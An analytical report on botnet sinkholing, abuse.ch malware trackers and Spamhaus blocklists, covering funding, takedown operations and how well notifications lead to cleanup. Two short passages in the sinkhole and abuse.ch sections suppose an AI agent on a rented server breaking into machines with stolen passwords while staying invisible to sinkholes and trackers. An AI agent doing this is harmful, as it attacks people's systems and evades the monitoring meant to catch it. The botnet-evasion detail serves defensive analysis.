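A report is useful only if the recipient acts on it. Shadowserver repeats its scans every day, so it can at least see how many machines still have a problem. After it began checking for a new flaw in BIND, a widely used program for looking up domain names, the number of unpatched machines fell by a quarter in two days, from 8,898 on 30 October 2025 to 6,653 on 1 November, according to a Shadowserver post.

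The reports should not be credited with all of that, because the machines' administrators could also have learned of the flaw from the software's makers, the press or their CSIRT, and some machines may simply have been switched off. Before-and-after counts cannot separate these causes. A proper test would delay the reports to randomly chosen networks and compare them with the rest. Vasek and Moore's experiment with individual reports about malware sites makes it plausible that Shadowserver's reports help, but an email about one site is different from a daily file that may contain thousands of lines.

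There are also signs that some owners neglect their devices. In early November 2025, just after the Australian government published an advisory about an implant called BadCandy, Shadowserver still saw it on around 15,000 Cisco devices. A January 2026 article in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* reported more than 10,000 Fortinet firewalls with a flaw that had been public for over five years. Shadowserver had only recently added that flaw to its daily reports, so the number mostly measures how owners had responded to other people's warnings.

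Kijewski complained of a "long tail of remediation". In his view, many organisations outside the largest 1% lack the money or knowledge to patch their systems or deal with a break-in. If he is right, more reports will not help these organisations much, and somebody else, such as their hosting provider, will have to fix the problems or insist that they be fixed.

### The funding crisis of 2020

The reports were free because Cisco, the network equipment maker, had been paying for them. Krebs on Security (2020) described Cisco as Shadowserver's main funder for more than 15 years. By 2020 Shadowserver's US operation had 1,340 servers in 104 racks in Cisco's data centre space in California, and Cisco provided seven of its technical and senior staff. Richard Perlotto, a Shadowserver director, told Krebs that many national response teams had no money and that Shadowserver "never charged them because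 Cisco paid the bill".

At the end of February 2020, Cisco told Shadowserver that it could no longer be the primary sponsor. Four of the seven staff left immediately. The other three were to leave on 26 May, and Shadowserver had to move every server out of the building by then. (Krebs gave 15 May, but that was the deadline for raising donors' money for the move.) Cisco declined to tell Krebs why it had withdrawn. The Mac Observer's *Shadowserver Keeps the Web Safe. Now it Needs Help* attributed the decision to "budget restructuring". Cisco said it would consider supporting Shadowserver as one member of a wider alliance, which the two had already been discussing.

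Shadowserver publicly appealed for $2.1 million on 16 March. It needed $400,000 within about two weeks to lease and equip a new data centre and move the servers, and $1.7 million to run the American operation until the end of the year. The next day, the counties of Silicon Valley went into lockdown because of COVID-19 (Shadowserver, 2020).

Shadowserver warned that without the money, most of its core services would end, including the daily reports to every subscriber. National CSIRTs would have lost a free source of information about infected machines in their countries. Criminals might have regained control of the millions of infected computers that were connecting to Shadowserver's sinkholes. Support for police investigations would have continued for a while, because a separate European organisation provided it, using money from the European Commission, national CSIRTs and banks. That work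 also used data from the American servers, so it would probably have suffered later.

Shadowserver got its deadline to move extended to 31 August and found a new data centre. About ten weeks after the crisis began, the security company Trend Micro committed $600,000, according to IPS News' *Shadowserver, an Internet Guardian, Finds a Lifeline*. Other companies and individuals also contributed, and in August 2022 Shadowserver publicly thanked those who had supported it since 2020.

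Perlotto said that Shadowserver had decided long before never to sell data about victims, because nobody should have to pay to learn that they are a victim. This attractive principle prevents Shadowserver from charging the people who benefit most.

### Who pays now

In its review of 2024, Shadowserver said its running costs were at least about $5 million a year. Fewer than 1% of its subscribers contributed, which would be about 90 organisations at most. The rest of the money came from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the philanthropist Craig Newmark, paid projects, other donations and the Shadowserver Alliance, a group of supporting organisations launched in October 2022.

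Judging by the commitments, the UK government had become the most important of these funders. It began in 2021 with a short project to recruit subscribers and install honeypots in Africa and the Indo-Pacific. African networks with direct subscriptions held 7% of the continent's IPv4 addresses at the end of that year and 44% at the end of 2024, so the money seems to have had an effect. The UK pledged £1 million in February 2024 and later expanded the commitment, agreeing to fund Shadowserver's core services until March 2025 and its projects in Africa and the Indo-Pacific until March 2027.

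Shadowserver did not publish each donor's contribution in that review, so the UK's share cannot be calculated. But a donor that pays for the core services of a $5 million organisation probably provides a large part of its budget. By comparison, Newmark's March 2023 grant, which Shadowserver called substantial, was $500,000, or about a tenth of the organisation's minimum annual costs.

Shadowserver has gained new supporters since the core grant's end date. Identity Digital, a domain name company, joined the Alliance in April 2025 (Identity Digital, 2025), where earlier partners included Mastercard and Avast. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is supporting a project, announced in August 2026, to help essential public organisations in Central and Eastern Europe, especially Ukraine. In November 2026 NATO added Shadowserver to a pool of organisations that can carry out its training and assistance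 projects, which may lead to paid work (Shadowserver, 2026).

None of these is an announced replacement for the UK's core grant. Project money also tends to be tied to a region and a list of tasks, while the data centre and its staff cost the same whichever region a donor prefers. Shadowserver could have plenty of projects and still struggle to pay for the daily reports.

The newer Common Good Cyber Fund aims to address this problem but is small. It pools money for cybersecurity non-profits from five governments, Newmark's philanthropic organisation and the Internet Society (Internet Society Foundation, 2026). In December 2026 it awarded $3.85 million to 14 organisations over two years (Afonso, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees*). The average grant is about $137,500 a year, less than 3% of what Shadowserver needs. The UK and Newmark are among the fund's donors, so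 a grant would not make a recipient fully independent of either.

Shadowserver's funding is more varied than in 2020, but it probably still depends heavily on a few donors. Losing the largest one would be less abrupt this time, because Shadowserver now runs its own data centre and no sponsor can give it three months to move out.

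## Botnet sinkholes and the notification of infected hosts

An internet-wide scan can't find an infected laptop behind a home router, because the laptop doesn't respond to unsolicited connections. But the malware on it still tries to contact its controller, and a sinkhole can record the attempt. In *Cybersecurity start with the basics*, a set of training slides about Shadowserver's services, Greene reports that Shadowserver's sinkholes log over 400 malware families.

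### From a captured domain to a warning

Suppose the malware in the parcel-notice case has infected 1,000 home computers, which all look up parcel-notice.example to find their controller. Analysts identify the domain by running a sample of the malware in a sandbox or reading its code.

To sinkhole a botnet's domain name, defenders need somebody with authority over the name to redirect it. A court can order a registrar or registry in its own jurisdiction to do so. A registry elsewhere may agree to do it voluntarily, and if the name is for sale, defenders can buy it. In 2014 Shadowserver set up a non-profit registrar, the Registrar of Last Resort, to help registries and police deal with such names.

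Once the domain name points to the sinkhole, the sinkhole logs the time and IP address of each infected computer that connects, but sends it no commands. Shadowserver adds these records to its daily reports so that access providers can warn affected customers.

Greene describes a hardware vendor that learned from one of these reports that 19 of its computers were infected with Torpig malware, even though they were fully patched and had up-to-date antivirus software. The case shows that a sinkhole can detect infections that a company's own tools have missed, though it is a success story told by an advocate of the service.

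### Domains generated by algorithm

A botnet that depends on one domain is easy to cut off, so many malware authors use a domain generation algorithm. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) explains that the malware and its owner run the same calculation from the same starting values, often including the date, to produce the same list of up to thousands of domain names a day. The infected machine tries the names and ignores those that don't work, so the owner has to register only one.

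Analysts who have worked out the algorithm can also run it to list next year's domain names. This fails if a starting value is unknown until the day the names are used. The Bedep malware family, for example, used exchange rates.

Defenders need far more domain names to cut criminals off from a botnet than to count its infected machines. If an algorithm produces 1,000 names a week, defenders must control or block all 52,000 names for the year, because missing one could be enough to revive the botnet. To count the machines, they need only a few names that the machines will eventually try. The volunteers who tracked Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, registered only some of its daily domains. Most of the infected machines still contacted one of the volunteers' sinkholes sooner or later, according to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten,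 Lone and colleagues, 2016).

Domain generation algorithms also produce names that innocent people already own. One algorithm used by Avalanche's customers generated arbres.com, which contains the French word for trees, and another combined dictionary words into researchmadness.com. Somebody has to check each registered name before a seizure, because a mistake takes a legitimate website offline.

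### Botnets without a domain to redirect

Some malware contacts its controller at a fixed IP address, so a registrar cannot redirect its traffic. If the hosting provider disconnects the server, the criminals lose control, but defenders can identify the infected machines only if they take over the address. Network operators can also divert traffic for a single address by announcing a more specific route to it, but this works only for traffic that crosses networks that accept the route.

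Peer-to-peer botnets are even harder to sinkhole. In GameOver Zeus, which stole login details, infected machines exchanged lists of one another's addresses, and the criminals picked some of them to relay commands and collect the stolen data. Infected machines turned to generated domains only if they lost contact with all their peers or received no updates for a week, so a sinkhole on those domains would normally have recorded only a minority of them.

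Defenders can instead join the botnet. Researchers at Yokohama National University ran machines that posed as members of ZeroAccess, a peer-to-peer botnet used for advertising fraud and bitcoin mining. The machines intercepted messages containing data on other infected computers and recorded about 12,000 addresses a day. This eavesdropping does not by itself stop other members from passing on commands, and the count depends on how much of the network the machines can reach.

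### Why addresses are not machines

A sinkhole records IP addresses, which press releases often count as computers. If an access provider has 1,000 customers with one infected computer each and gives them new addresses every day, one day's log contains 1,000 addresses, but a week's log can contain 7,000 without any new infections. An office with 200 infected computers behind one shared gateway adds only one address, however long the log runs. Together, these 1,200 infected computers appear as 1,001 addresses in a day and up to 7,001 in a week.

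The two errors work in opposite directions, but they won't necessarily cancel out, because providers differ in how often they change customers' addresses and how many customers share one. Van Eeten and colleagues used daily averages because earlier research had found that address changes distort the count mainly over periods longer than 24 hours. Their figures are therefore reasonable for comparing networks but probably far too low as totals.

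An address can also point to the wrong machine. The same team was puzzled to find hosting companies in the sinkhole data, because the malware infected Windows computers in homes and offices. They suggested that some hosts also sell internet access and that some customers run Windows on rented servers. They also suggested that a rented server might belong to a virtual private network (VPN), so that an infected computer elsewhere showed up under the server's address. Suspending such a server would cut off everyone using the VPN and leave the computer infected.

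### Avalanche and its 848,000 domains

Avalanche was a criminal hosting service that rented domain names and layers of intermediary servers to other criminals. It operated for seven years and supported about 20 malware families. Hacked machines relayed traffic to the real control servers, and Avalanche kept switching between these machines, so disconnecting one achieved little.

German prosecutors and police led a four-year investigation that ended in late November 2016 with a coordinated operation involving 30 countries. Shadowserver's *Avalanche* (2016) reports five arrests and 39 seized servers. Even in this police operation, about 85% of the servers (221 of 260) went offline because of abuse reports to their hosting providers.

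The Fraunhofer research institute FKIE calculated the 832,000 domain names, under 60 top-level domains, that the malware might use over the following year. Shadowserver helped build the sinkholes and worked with the registries. According to Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018), the partners used court orders where they could get them and relied on the registries' cooperation elsewhere.

They had to repeat the exercise in 2017 because the infected machines were still generating new names. Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017) puts that year's total at over 848,000 domains, although Shadowserver's post of the following year gives 840,000. Nearly all of these names were unregistered, so neither figure is a count of criminal websites. Le Pochat and colleagues counted 3,719 registered domains among the names to be dealt with in 2017, fewer than one in 200. Investigators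 classified 1,397 of them as harmless and 1,145 as malicious, and the other 1,177 were already sinkholed. The registries blocked anyone from registering the remaining names.

The first operation mostly blocked domain names, on a very large scale, although an official statement that CircleID (2016) reprinted called it the "largest-ever use of sinkholing". Blocking protected the victims as well as sinkholing would have, but it produces no log of infected machines to notify, because a blocked name doesn't direct them to a server that could record them.

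Sorting the registered names by hand was slow, so Le Pochat and colleagues trained a model to classify them. With people checking the most difficult cases, it classified 97.6% of the 2017 and 2018 domains correctly, and it reduced the investigators' manual work in 2019 by 76.9%. At that accuracy, a round the size of 2017's would include about 60 mistakes, some of them legitimate sites wrongly marked for seizure and others criminal domains left alone.

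Acting under court orders in 2017, the FBI and its partners sinkholed 1,500 domains used by Andromeda, a botnet that installed other malware. The sinkholes received connections from about two million IP addresses in the first 48 hours.

They had missed one Andromeda domain, which ended in .ru. It came up for sale in 2018. Shadowserver bought it and pointed it at the sinkholes that August, and more than two million additional addresses appeared. Shadowserver then lost the domain for part of October and November because of a mistaken abuse report. The reporter had presumably seen infected machines contacting the domain and taken it for a live controller.

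Legal authority over the domains was as easy to lose as control of them. German court orders were not available for the third round, so the FBI and the US Department of Justice obtained US orders, and registries elsewhere cooperated partly because of supporting letters from the German prosecutor. The fourth round, in 2019, covered five years' worth of domain names at once and brought the total to more than 4.3 million.

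### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in May 2024, shows how the sources of victim data have changed. Its first phase included a live sinkhole for SmokeLoader, a program that installs other malware, and Shadowserver passed on data about the infections the sinkhole recorded. In later phases, much of the victim data came from the criminals' databases.

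In the November 2025 phase of Operation Endgame, for example, police and their partners took down or disrupted 1,025 servers but only 20 domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *Operation Endgame Dismantles 1,025 Malware Servers*. One target was Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords and other data from infected computers. Its seized databases recorded 86 million thefts from 525,303 IP addresses between March and November 2025.

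Shadowserver's *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2025) describes how victims were to learn that they had been infected. The night before the public announcement, Shadowserver sent the victims' IP addresses to national CSIRTs and more than 10,000 network owners, who had to identify and warn the people behind them. People could also check their email addresses on Have I Been Pwned, a website that collects leaked login details, or on a Dutch police site. In December, further seized data raised the total to 567,215 IP addresses, and Shadowserver sent a second report.

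Unlike a sinkhole's log, these records show what the criminals stole as well as who contacted them, but they are also older. Van Eeten and colleagues wrote that infection data is useless for cleanup after only a few weeks, and some of the Rhadamanthys entries were eight months old. A provider may no longer know which customer had an IP address in March. A late warning is still better than none, because a stolen password remains useful to criminals until somebody changes it.

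Later phases were smaller in servers but still produced large numbers of stolen logins:

| Phase | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Victim data recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 567,215 IP addresses (Rhadamanthys) |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | 27 million logins |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | 6.4 million logins |

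The June figures come from Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026), and those for November 2026 from Shadowserver's news page. In June the police also used routes other than network owners to reach victims. On the day of the police announcement, the Dutch volunteer group DIVD wrote directly to owners of websites hacked by SocGholish, according to its *Victim Notification Operation Endgame* (2026). The Canadian police report in *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* (RCMP, 2026) that the police action also cleaned infected WordPress sites.

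Police can seize a botnet without stopping its owners, or their competitors, from building another. StealC appears twice in the table because police had to target it again five months later. According to TechNadu's *Not the End Yet*, DanaBot, a target in May 2025, was also back after about six months, and the security company Fortinet had noticed SmokeLoader's return. The threat-intelligence vendor Recorded Future (2026) found that new programs for installing malware had replaced those disrupted in 2024.

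### Whether infected machines get cleaned

After years of daily reports from Avalanche's sinkholes, a very large number of machines were still infected. Shadowserver recorded about 1.3 million addresses a day in the second year and 1.6 million at the start of the third, and called the cleanup "disappointingly slow". In January 2020, more than two million addresses were still contacting the network. The rise doesn't show that infections increased, because the newly acquired .ru domain exposed machines that the sinkholes had previously missed.

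AbuseHUB offered a better test of whether sharing data helps. Nine Dutch internet providers, the .nl registry and the national research network created it to collect abuse data and distribute it among themselves. Its members covered over 90% of the country's broadband market. Van Eeten and colleagues evaluated it for the Dutch government, which had helped fund AbuseHUB. They used eight datasets on infected machines, mostly from sinkholes, and three of the datasets went back to 2011. They compared the Netherlands with 61 other countries, and AbuseHUB's members with other Dutch networks.

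Dutch providers did very well, scoring between 50 and 60 on almost every measure, where 60 marked the country whose providers had the fewest infections per subscriber. But they had scored about as well before AbuseHUB started, which left little room to improve. Cleanup seemed to speed up slightly compared with other countries, but this also began before the launch. The team called the evidence for AbuseHUB's effect inconclusive.

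The comparison within the Netherlands looks more favourable. The large broadband providers accounted for about 80% of Dutch infections in 2010, and AbuseHUB's members for about 61% in 2015. The team concluded that members had improved faster than non-members. This may be right, but the two figures come from different datasets and don't cover exactly the same networks. The members also chose to join, and providers that volunteer may already be trying harder than the rest.

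The evaluation also claims that countries with a long-established national anti-botnet programme had fewer infections than countries without one, except for GameOver Zeus. Its rankings, in which a higher number means fewer infections, don't support this. For Conficker in 2015, the five countries without a programme had an average rank of 46, compared with 43 for the six with established programmes. The countries without a programme did better in five of the six datasets. Because the countries were few and chosen by hand, this is not evidence that the programmes did harm, but it also gives no reason to think they worked.

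Two earlier studies from the same research group also had disappointing results. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examined the cleanup of Conficker across 60 countries, and another study looked at the German and Spanish national support centres for infected users. Van Eeten and colleagues summarise the effect in both as "rather limited" and blame the scale of the efforts. Microsoft's data suggested that about 1% of Windows computers were infected at any moment, roughly a hundred times the number covered by the German and Spanish centres' notifications.

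Some providers made the shortage worse by waiting until two independent feeds listed a customer before sending a warning. This rule protected customers from false alarms, but it discarded over 90% of the data, because feeds overlap so little that an infected machine typically had less than a 1% chance of appearing in two at once. False alarms are rare in sinkhole logs, so one listing should usually be enough to justify an email, if not a suspension.

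It is less certain what a provider should do next. It can email or telephone the customer, or confine the connection to a walled garden. AbuseHUB's members each had their own rules, and their infection rates differed by a factor of ten on some measures, but the evaluation could not link those differences to particular methods. It recommended that providers try different methods on comparable groups of customers and record which machines were cleaned, since existing practice rested on common sense and anecdote.

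Police sometimes remove the malware themselves, so that cleanup doesn't depend on the owner reading a warning. In August 2023 the FBI deleted Qakbot from infected computers under a US court order, and the 2024 phase of Operation Endgame included remotely removing SmokeLoader. But this means the authorities change software on the computers of people who have done nothing wrong, and it may leave behind other malware that the deleted program installed.

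### What a sinkhole cannot record

A sinkhole can record a machine only if software on it tries to contact a domain, address or network that defenders have captured. Researchers have estimated that there are hundreds of botnets, and a log from one botnet omits machines infected only by others. New malware does not appear in the logs until analysts have studied it and someone has taken over its domains, while old malware can keep appearing for years after its owners have lost control. Sinkhole data therefore tends to cover past threats better than current ones.

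Sinkhole data does not include software that never contacts a captured controller, however much damage that software does. It might work without a controller, or take its instructions through an ordinary commercial service whose domain no court would hand over. An AI agent on a rented server could also be absent from the data if it used a commercial model and communicated only with its targets and the model's provider.

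## The abuse.ch trackers for malware links and botnet controllers

Defenders usually need a court or a registry to set up a sinkhole, but anyone who finds a malware download link can report it. Volunteers submit these links to abuse.ch, a Swiss project that has automated most of the later steps. Its software tests the links, shares them with blocklists and notifies the hosting companies. Roman Hüssy founded the project in 2008 and ran it mostly alone for many years (abuse.ch, 2022).

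### The six platforms

The abuse.ch home page lists six public platforms. The server in the parcel-notice case both distributed the malware and controlled the infected machines, and the table shows what each platform might hold about it.

| Platform | What it collects | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| URLhaus | Links from which malware can be downloaded | The link in the fake delivery email |
| MalwareBazaar | Malware samples | The file behind the link |
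| ThreatFox | Indicators associated with malware | The controller's domain and IP address |
| Feodo Tracker | Controllers of a few very active botnets | None, unless the malware belonged to one of those botnets |
| SSL Blacklist | Certificates and connection patterns typical of malware | The certificate on the controller |
| YARAify | YARA rules, which are patterns for recognising malware files | A rule that matches the file and its variants |

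All six appear in abuse.ch's *Terms of Use* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026. But Feodo Tracker's list has been empty since Operation Endgame, presumably because the police disrupted the botnets it followed. Other botnets still have many controllers. Spamhaus's *Botnet Threat Update Jan - Jun 2026* counts 4,244 in the United States alone, 16% fewer than in the previous period. A company that relies on Feodo Tracker to block controllers therefore gets no protection, although its firewall may still be downloading the list without error.

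In *SSLBL Suricata Ruleset*, a discussion among users of the IPFire firewall, one user warns that Feodo Tracker's "aggressive" list contains everything the tracker has ever detected, including machines that their owners have since cleaned.

URLhaus accepts only links that lead directly to a live malware file. The rules in abuse.ch's *URLhaus API* exclude phishing pages, adware and links that redirect to another site. MalwareBazaar and ThreatFox also require a connection to malware. If a researcher found a rented server on which an AI agent was breaking into other machines with stolen passwords and no malware, the stated rules wouldn't allow the researcher to submit it to any of the three.

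### From a submitted link to an abuse report

A researcher who receives one of the parcel-notice emails logs in to URLhaus and enters the exact link. abuse.ch doesn't accept anonymous submissions, but it will hide the contributor's name from the public. If the criminal serves the file only to visitors in Britain, the researcher marks this with a tag, and URLhaus tries to download the file from a British IP address.

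URLhaus regenerates most of its public lists every five minutes and its list for mail filters every minute. It also passes malware links to other blocklist operators, which in 2018 included Spamhaus, SURBL and Google Safe Browsing, according to abuse.ch's *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018).

URLhaus next looks up the network's abuse address in a database from the company Abusix and emails a report automatically. When abuse.ch began doing this in June 2018, Hüssy was surprised by how many reports bounced. Some mailboxes were full or didn't exist. Spam filters rejected reports because they contained the malicious link being reported. Some support desks accepted mail only from customers. Others asked the sender to click a confirmation link or fill in a web form, which doesn't work for automated reports. GoDaddy and DreamHost replied under a new subject line without quoting the report,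 so abuse.ch couldn't tell which link they meant.

URLhaus keeps checking a link until it no longer delivers malware. It has to examine the content because a hacked website may return an ordinary page at the same URL once its owner has cleaned it. A criminal could also evade the check by recognising URLhaus's IP address and sending it an error page while still serving malware to other visitors.

### How quickly hosting companies reacted

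In August 2018 abuse.ch began measuring, to within about an hour, how long content stayed online after it sent a report. By October the mean was 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes over 38,924 reports. Of more than 600 hosting providers, 104 averaged under six hours and 13 under one hour. The next mean it published, in January 2019, was 8 days, 10 hours and 24 minutes (abuse.ch, 2019).

Either delay was far too long for Emotet, the malware behind most of these links. Emotet spam went out almost every day, and abuse.ch argued that hosts needed to remove the files within hours.

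The means are a poor guide to the typical delay, though. If hosts removed nine of ten malware sites after 12 hours and the tenth after 30 days, the mean would be almost three and a half days, about seven times the delay for most of the sites.

If the tenth site never goes offline, abuse.ch's method leaves it out and the mean drops to 12 hours. In October 2018 abuse.ch acknowledged that its averages left out some sites that had been active for more than three months. Its mean therefore overstates the typical delay when a few hosts react very late, but hosts that never react don't raise it.

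The figures for individual networks show how misleading this can be. Numbers in brackets are malware links that were still active.

| Network | Mean in October 2018 | Mean in January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinanet | 1 day 10 hours (108) | 1 month 10 days (256) |
| China Unicom | 2 days 6 hours (71) | 1 month 23 days (163) |
| Cloudflare | 1 day 23 hours (117) | 13 days 7 hours (67) |
| DigitalOcean | 3 days 14 hours (295) | 6 days 13 hours (307) |
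| Critical Case | 22 hours (151) | 22 hours (151) |

Chinanet looked fairly quick to take links down in October, probably because the average included only links that had gone offline soon after a report. As older links went offline, the average began to include delays of weeks or months. The same effect may explain part of the rise in the overall mean, so the rise is weak evidence that hosts became slower.

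Critical Case, an Italian network, had exactly the same average and number of active links on both dates. Unless abuse.ch failed to update the entry, it seems no malware there went offline in almost four months, yet the network's average stayed under a day.

A median that included the active sites would avoid both problems. If more than half of the sites went offline within a day, the median would be under a day, however long the others stayed up. abuse.ch gave no median in either post. It also had no comparison group of unreported sites, many of which get cleaned up anyway, as happened in Vasek and Moore's experiment.

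There seem to be no public reaction times for 2025 or 2026. In November 2026 abuse.ch's *Statistics* page for URLhaus carried only a notice that the statistics were unavailable. The nearest substitutes are the running totals in abuse.ch (2024), which list 3.2 million malware sites shared, 3.18 million taken down and 4.12 million takedown notices sent. Almost every site eventually went offline, but the totals don't show how long this took. They also don't separate the sites that hosts removed because of a report from those that the criminals had abandoned.

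### Volunteers, mistakes and hacked websites

In URLhaus's first ten months, 265 researchers together submitted an average of 300 links a day. abuse.ch now has a community of 15,000, although it doesn't say how many contribute regularly. Its own account, *User abuse_ch*, had shared 77,293 links by the end of January 2026. That is less than 3% of the 3.2 million sites, so URLhaus depends mainly on outsiders.

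It is harder to tell how many outsiders supply most of the data. In July 2026 abuse.ch opened a Community Hub to give volunteers more recognition (abuse.ch (2026)). The hub has a badge for 100,000 contributions, according to abuse.ch's *about the community hub*. Contributions from 53 accounts at that level would equal the 5.3 million items the community had shared by November 2024. The badge doesn't prove that so few people supply most of the data, but if they do, losing a handful of them would leave a large gap.

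The hub also ranks its top ten contributors by number of submissions in the past 30 days. This seems a questionable incentive, because a volunteer who spends a week tracing one well-hidden controller will rank far below someone whose script submits hundreds of similar links.

abuse.ch relies on people to find mistakes as well. Spamhaus's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that users can flag a wrong URLhaus entry on the website. In MalwareBazaar, an administrator reviews files by hand after users complain about them, and abuse.ch bans contributors who upload harmless ones. In 2025 it also began publishing a list of false positives. This helps companies that have already copied a wrong entry into their own systems, where abuse.ch can't delete it.

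Many entries correctly identify malicious links on sites whose owners are innocent, because Emotet's operators often put their files on hacked websites. If they hack a florist's site, URLhaus records the exact malicious link, but two of its blocklists list whole domains and would block the entire site. To limit the damage, URLhaus puts a domain on these lists only if it is serving malware or was added to URLhaus in the past 48 hours. A florist who cleans up within an hour may therefore stay blocked for two days.

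URLhaus also leaves the million most popular domains off these two lists, because one malicious upload could otherwise get a service with millions of users blocked. The exemption doesn't protect the florist, and anyone who relies only on the domain lists can still reach malware on a popular file-sharing site.

ThreatFox has a field that shows whether a listed site was hacked. A May 2026 entry in abuse.ch's *ThreatFox IOCs* (2026) describes a controller for the password-stealing program Loki and marks the site as not compromised. The domain looks like a lighting company's name with a "q" in place of the "g", so a criminal probably registered it.

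Even a conscientious host may not find malware before somebody reports it. Codeberg, a volunteer-run site for sharing source code, describes this problem in *how blocklists prevent the internet to be decentralized and safe*. Its users sometimes upload malware so new that large commercial scanners miss it, and a free scanner did not help. Codeberg tries to handle abuse reports within a few hours, but one piece of malware was downloaded several thousand times before it was removed.

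### Paying for the platforms

In October 2020, Hüssy publicly described the difficulty of running abuse.ch as a non-profit project. After a fundraising campaign, abuse.ch became a research project at Bern University of Applied Sciences in April 2021, according to its *Blog*. In August 2022, Spamhaus Technology, which sells Spamhaus's data, also became the main licensee of abuse.ch's data. Hüssy said maintaining the project in his spare time had become "untenable".

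In July 2025 abuse.ch (2025) announced that organisations that profited from its data without contributing much would have to pay. Its costs had grown, other companies were building products on its free data, and looking for sponsors was taking up time Hüssy could have spent finding malware. Spamhaus had by then put hundreds of thousands of dollars into the platforms.

The platforms also kept failing under the load. abuse.ch's *Community First* (2024) blamed a small group of very heavy users, most of whom shared nothing in return. To control them, abuse.ch required users to log in from 30 June 2025. When Hüssy launched ThreatFox in 2021, he wanted threat intelligence to be free and available without registration.

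These reasons are convincing. Shadowserver kept its reports free when Cisco withdrew its funding, and it still depends on a few donors. abuse.ch now has steadier funding but depends heavily on one company.

Under the current terms, commercial users may need a subscription for URLhaus, MalwareBazaar and ThreatFox. The other three platforms are free for everyone, including Feodo Tracker, which is empty. The 2025 announcement promised free access to people who contribute data, but the terms require businesses to pay while they contribute for six months. abuse.ch and Spamhaus then decide at their discretion whether the business has shared enough to qualify for free access. The terms also forbid using the data to train AI models without Spamhaus's written consent.

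In 2018 abuse.ch urged network owners to download a free URLhaus feed every 15 minutes and act on it. A hosting company is a commercial user, so it may now have to pay for the data, which could affect takedowns. Nothing in the terms suggests a charge for receiving abuse reports by email. Small hosts with little money for abuse handling seem the most likely to go without the feed.

Public objections from users are hard to find. abuse.ch conceded that changes to a trusted system can cause "unease", but didn't describe any particular complaint. Volunteers could reasonably object that they gave their work to a free public resource and a company now sells it. But companies were already making money from that work and giving nothing back, and at least some of the income now supports the platforms.

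The complaints on record are more practical. The IPFire user reported that URLhaus timed out three or four times a month. In November 2026, the makers of Cortex XSOAR, a program that automates security work, had to repair its URLhaus connection because abuse.ch had retired the old download address. The program now requires a personal access key. Any home-made script still using the old address would have stopped receiving new links.

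## Spamhaus blocklists as pressure on hosting providers

URLhaus emails abuse reports to hosting companies, but these are only requests, and a company loses nothing by ignoring them. Spamhaus, abuse.ch's main partner, also emails hosting companies about abuse, but it can follow up by adding their IP addresses to blocklists that mail providers use to refuse mail. If a host still does nothing, its honest customers may find their own mail blocked, and they will complain to the host.

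### From one address to a whole network

If the hosting company in the parcel-notice case had ignored the report about its customer's malware server, Spamhaus could have added the server's IP address to the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL), its general list of addresses involved in spam and other abuse. Spamhaus emails the responsible network whenever it adds an entry. It may also make an "informational listing", which warns the network but blocks nothing.

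The first real listing mainly hurts the criminal. A mail server that uses the Spamhaus Block List (SBL) looks up the IP address of any machine that tries to deliver mail to it and refuses the connection if the address is listed. Spamhaus rebuilds the list every five minutes, so changes take effect quickly. Some filters also look up the IP addresses behind the links in a message, so a listing can affect a web server that never sends mail.

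If the problem continues, Spamhaus may escalate by listing addresses that have no part in the abuse. Its policy allows it to list the host's own infrastructure, wider ranges of the host's addresses, or the entire network. A wider range might be a block of 256 addresses, the example InterLIR (2023), an IP address marketplace, gives its customers.

Suppose a host has 4,096 addresses with one customer on each, and one customer is a criminal. The first listing covers only the criminal's address. Listing the surrounding block affects 255 other customers, and listing the whole network affects 4,095. A florist in the same block, whose emailed invoice bounces with an error message that mentions Spamhaus, telephones the host to complain. The host now has to weigh the criminal's monthly fee against the fees of everyone who might leave.

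Listing the host's infrastructure can have a similar effect with far fewer entries. If Spamhaus lists the host's outgoing mail server, every customer who sends mail through it is affected. SpamAssassin, a free mail filter, can also check the name servers behind any domain that a message mentions. If the host's name servers are on the SBL, a link to the florist's website could make a message look suspicious no matter who sent it.

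This pressure depends on how many mail providers use the list. Spamhaus claims its data protects billions of mailboxes, and Word to the Wise, a blog about email delivery, published a 2018 error message in which Microsoft rejected mail because of a Spamhaus listing. In *Spamhaus flags any IP announced by our ASN as a criminal network* (2023), a discussion on the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list, someone doubted that any internet provider would reject mail on this basis. Another operator, Randy Bush, replied that his network did so automatically.

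The pressure can work quickly. In 2011 Spamhaus asked A2B Internet, a Dutch company that supplied connectivity to data centres, to cut off a host called CyberBunker. A2B claimed the accusation rested on a single spam message and agreed to block only the address that had sent it. Spamhaus then listed all of A2B's addresses. A2B gave in after about 24 hours and later sued, according to Virus Bulletin's *Dutch ISP sues Spamhaus for 'extortion'* (2011).

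In *Policy in Action*, Spamhaus's industry liaison, Stith (2024), called escalating a last resort and said there were very few escalations. He gave four triggers: failing to resolve a problem, lying about having resolved it, not responding, and refusing to act. The policy sets no deadline. It refers only to "a significant period of time" during which a network ignores its listings, so a host can't know in advance how long it has.

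### Which list refuses what

Spamhaus publishes several lists, and a host's customers will notice some much more than others.

| List | Contents | Main users | What they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | 30,000 to 40,000 entries, both single addresses and ranges | Mail providers | Mail, usually at the first connection |
| Botnet Controller List (BCL) | 500 to 2,000 single addresses | Networks and companies, in routers and firewalls | All traffic |
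| Don't Route Or Peer (DROP) | Address ranges that criminals have hijacked or leased | Backbone carriers and other networks | All traffic |
| Domain Blocklist (DBL) | Domain names | Mail providers | Mail that mentions the domain, usually after the server has received it |

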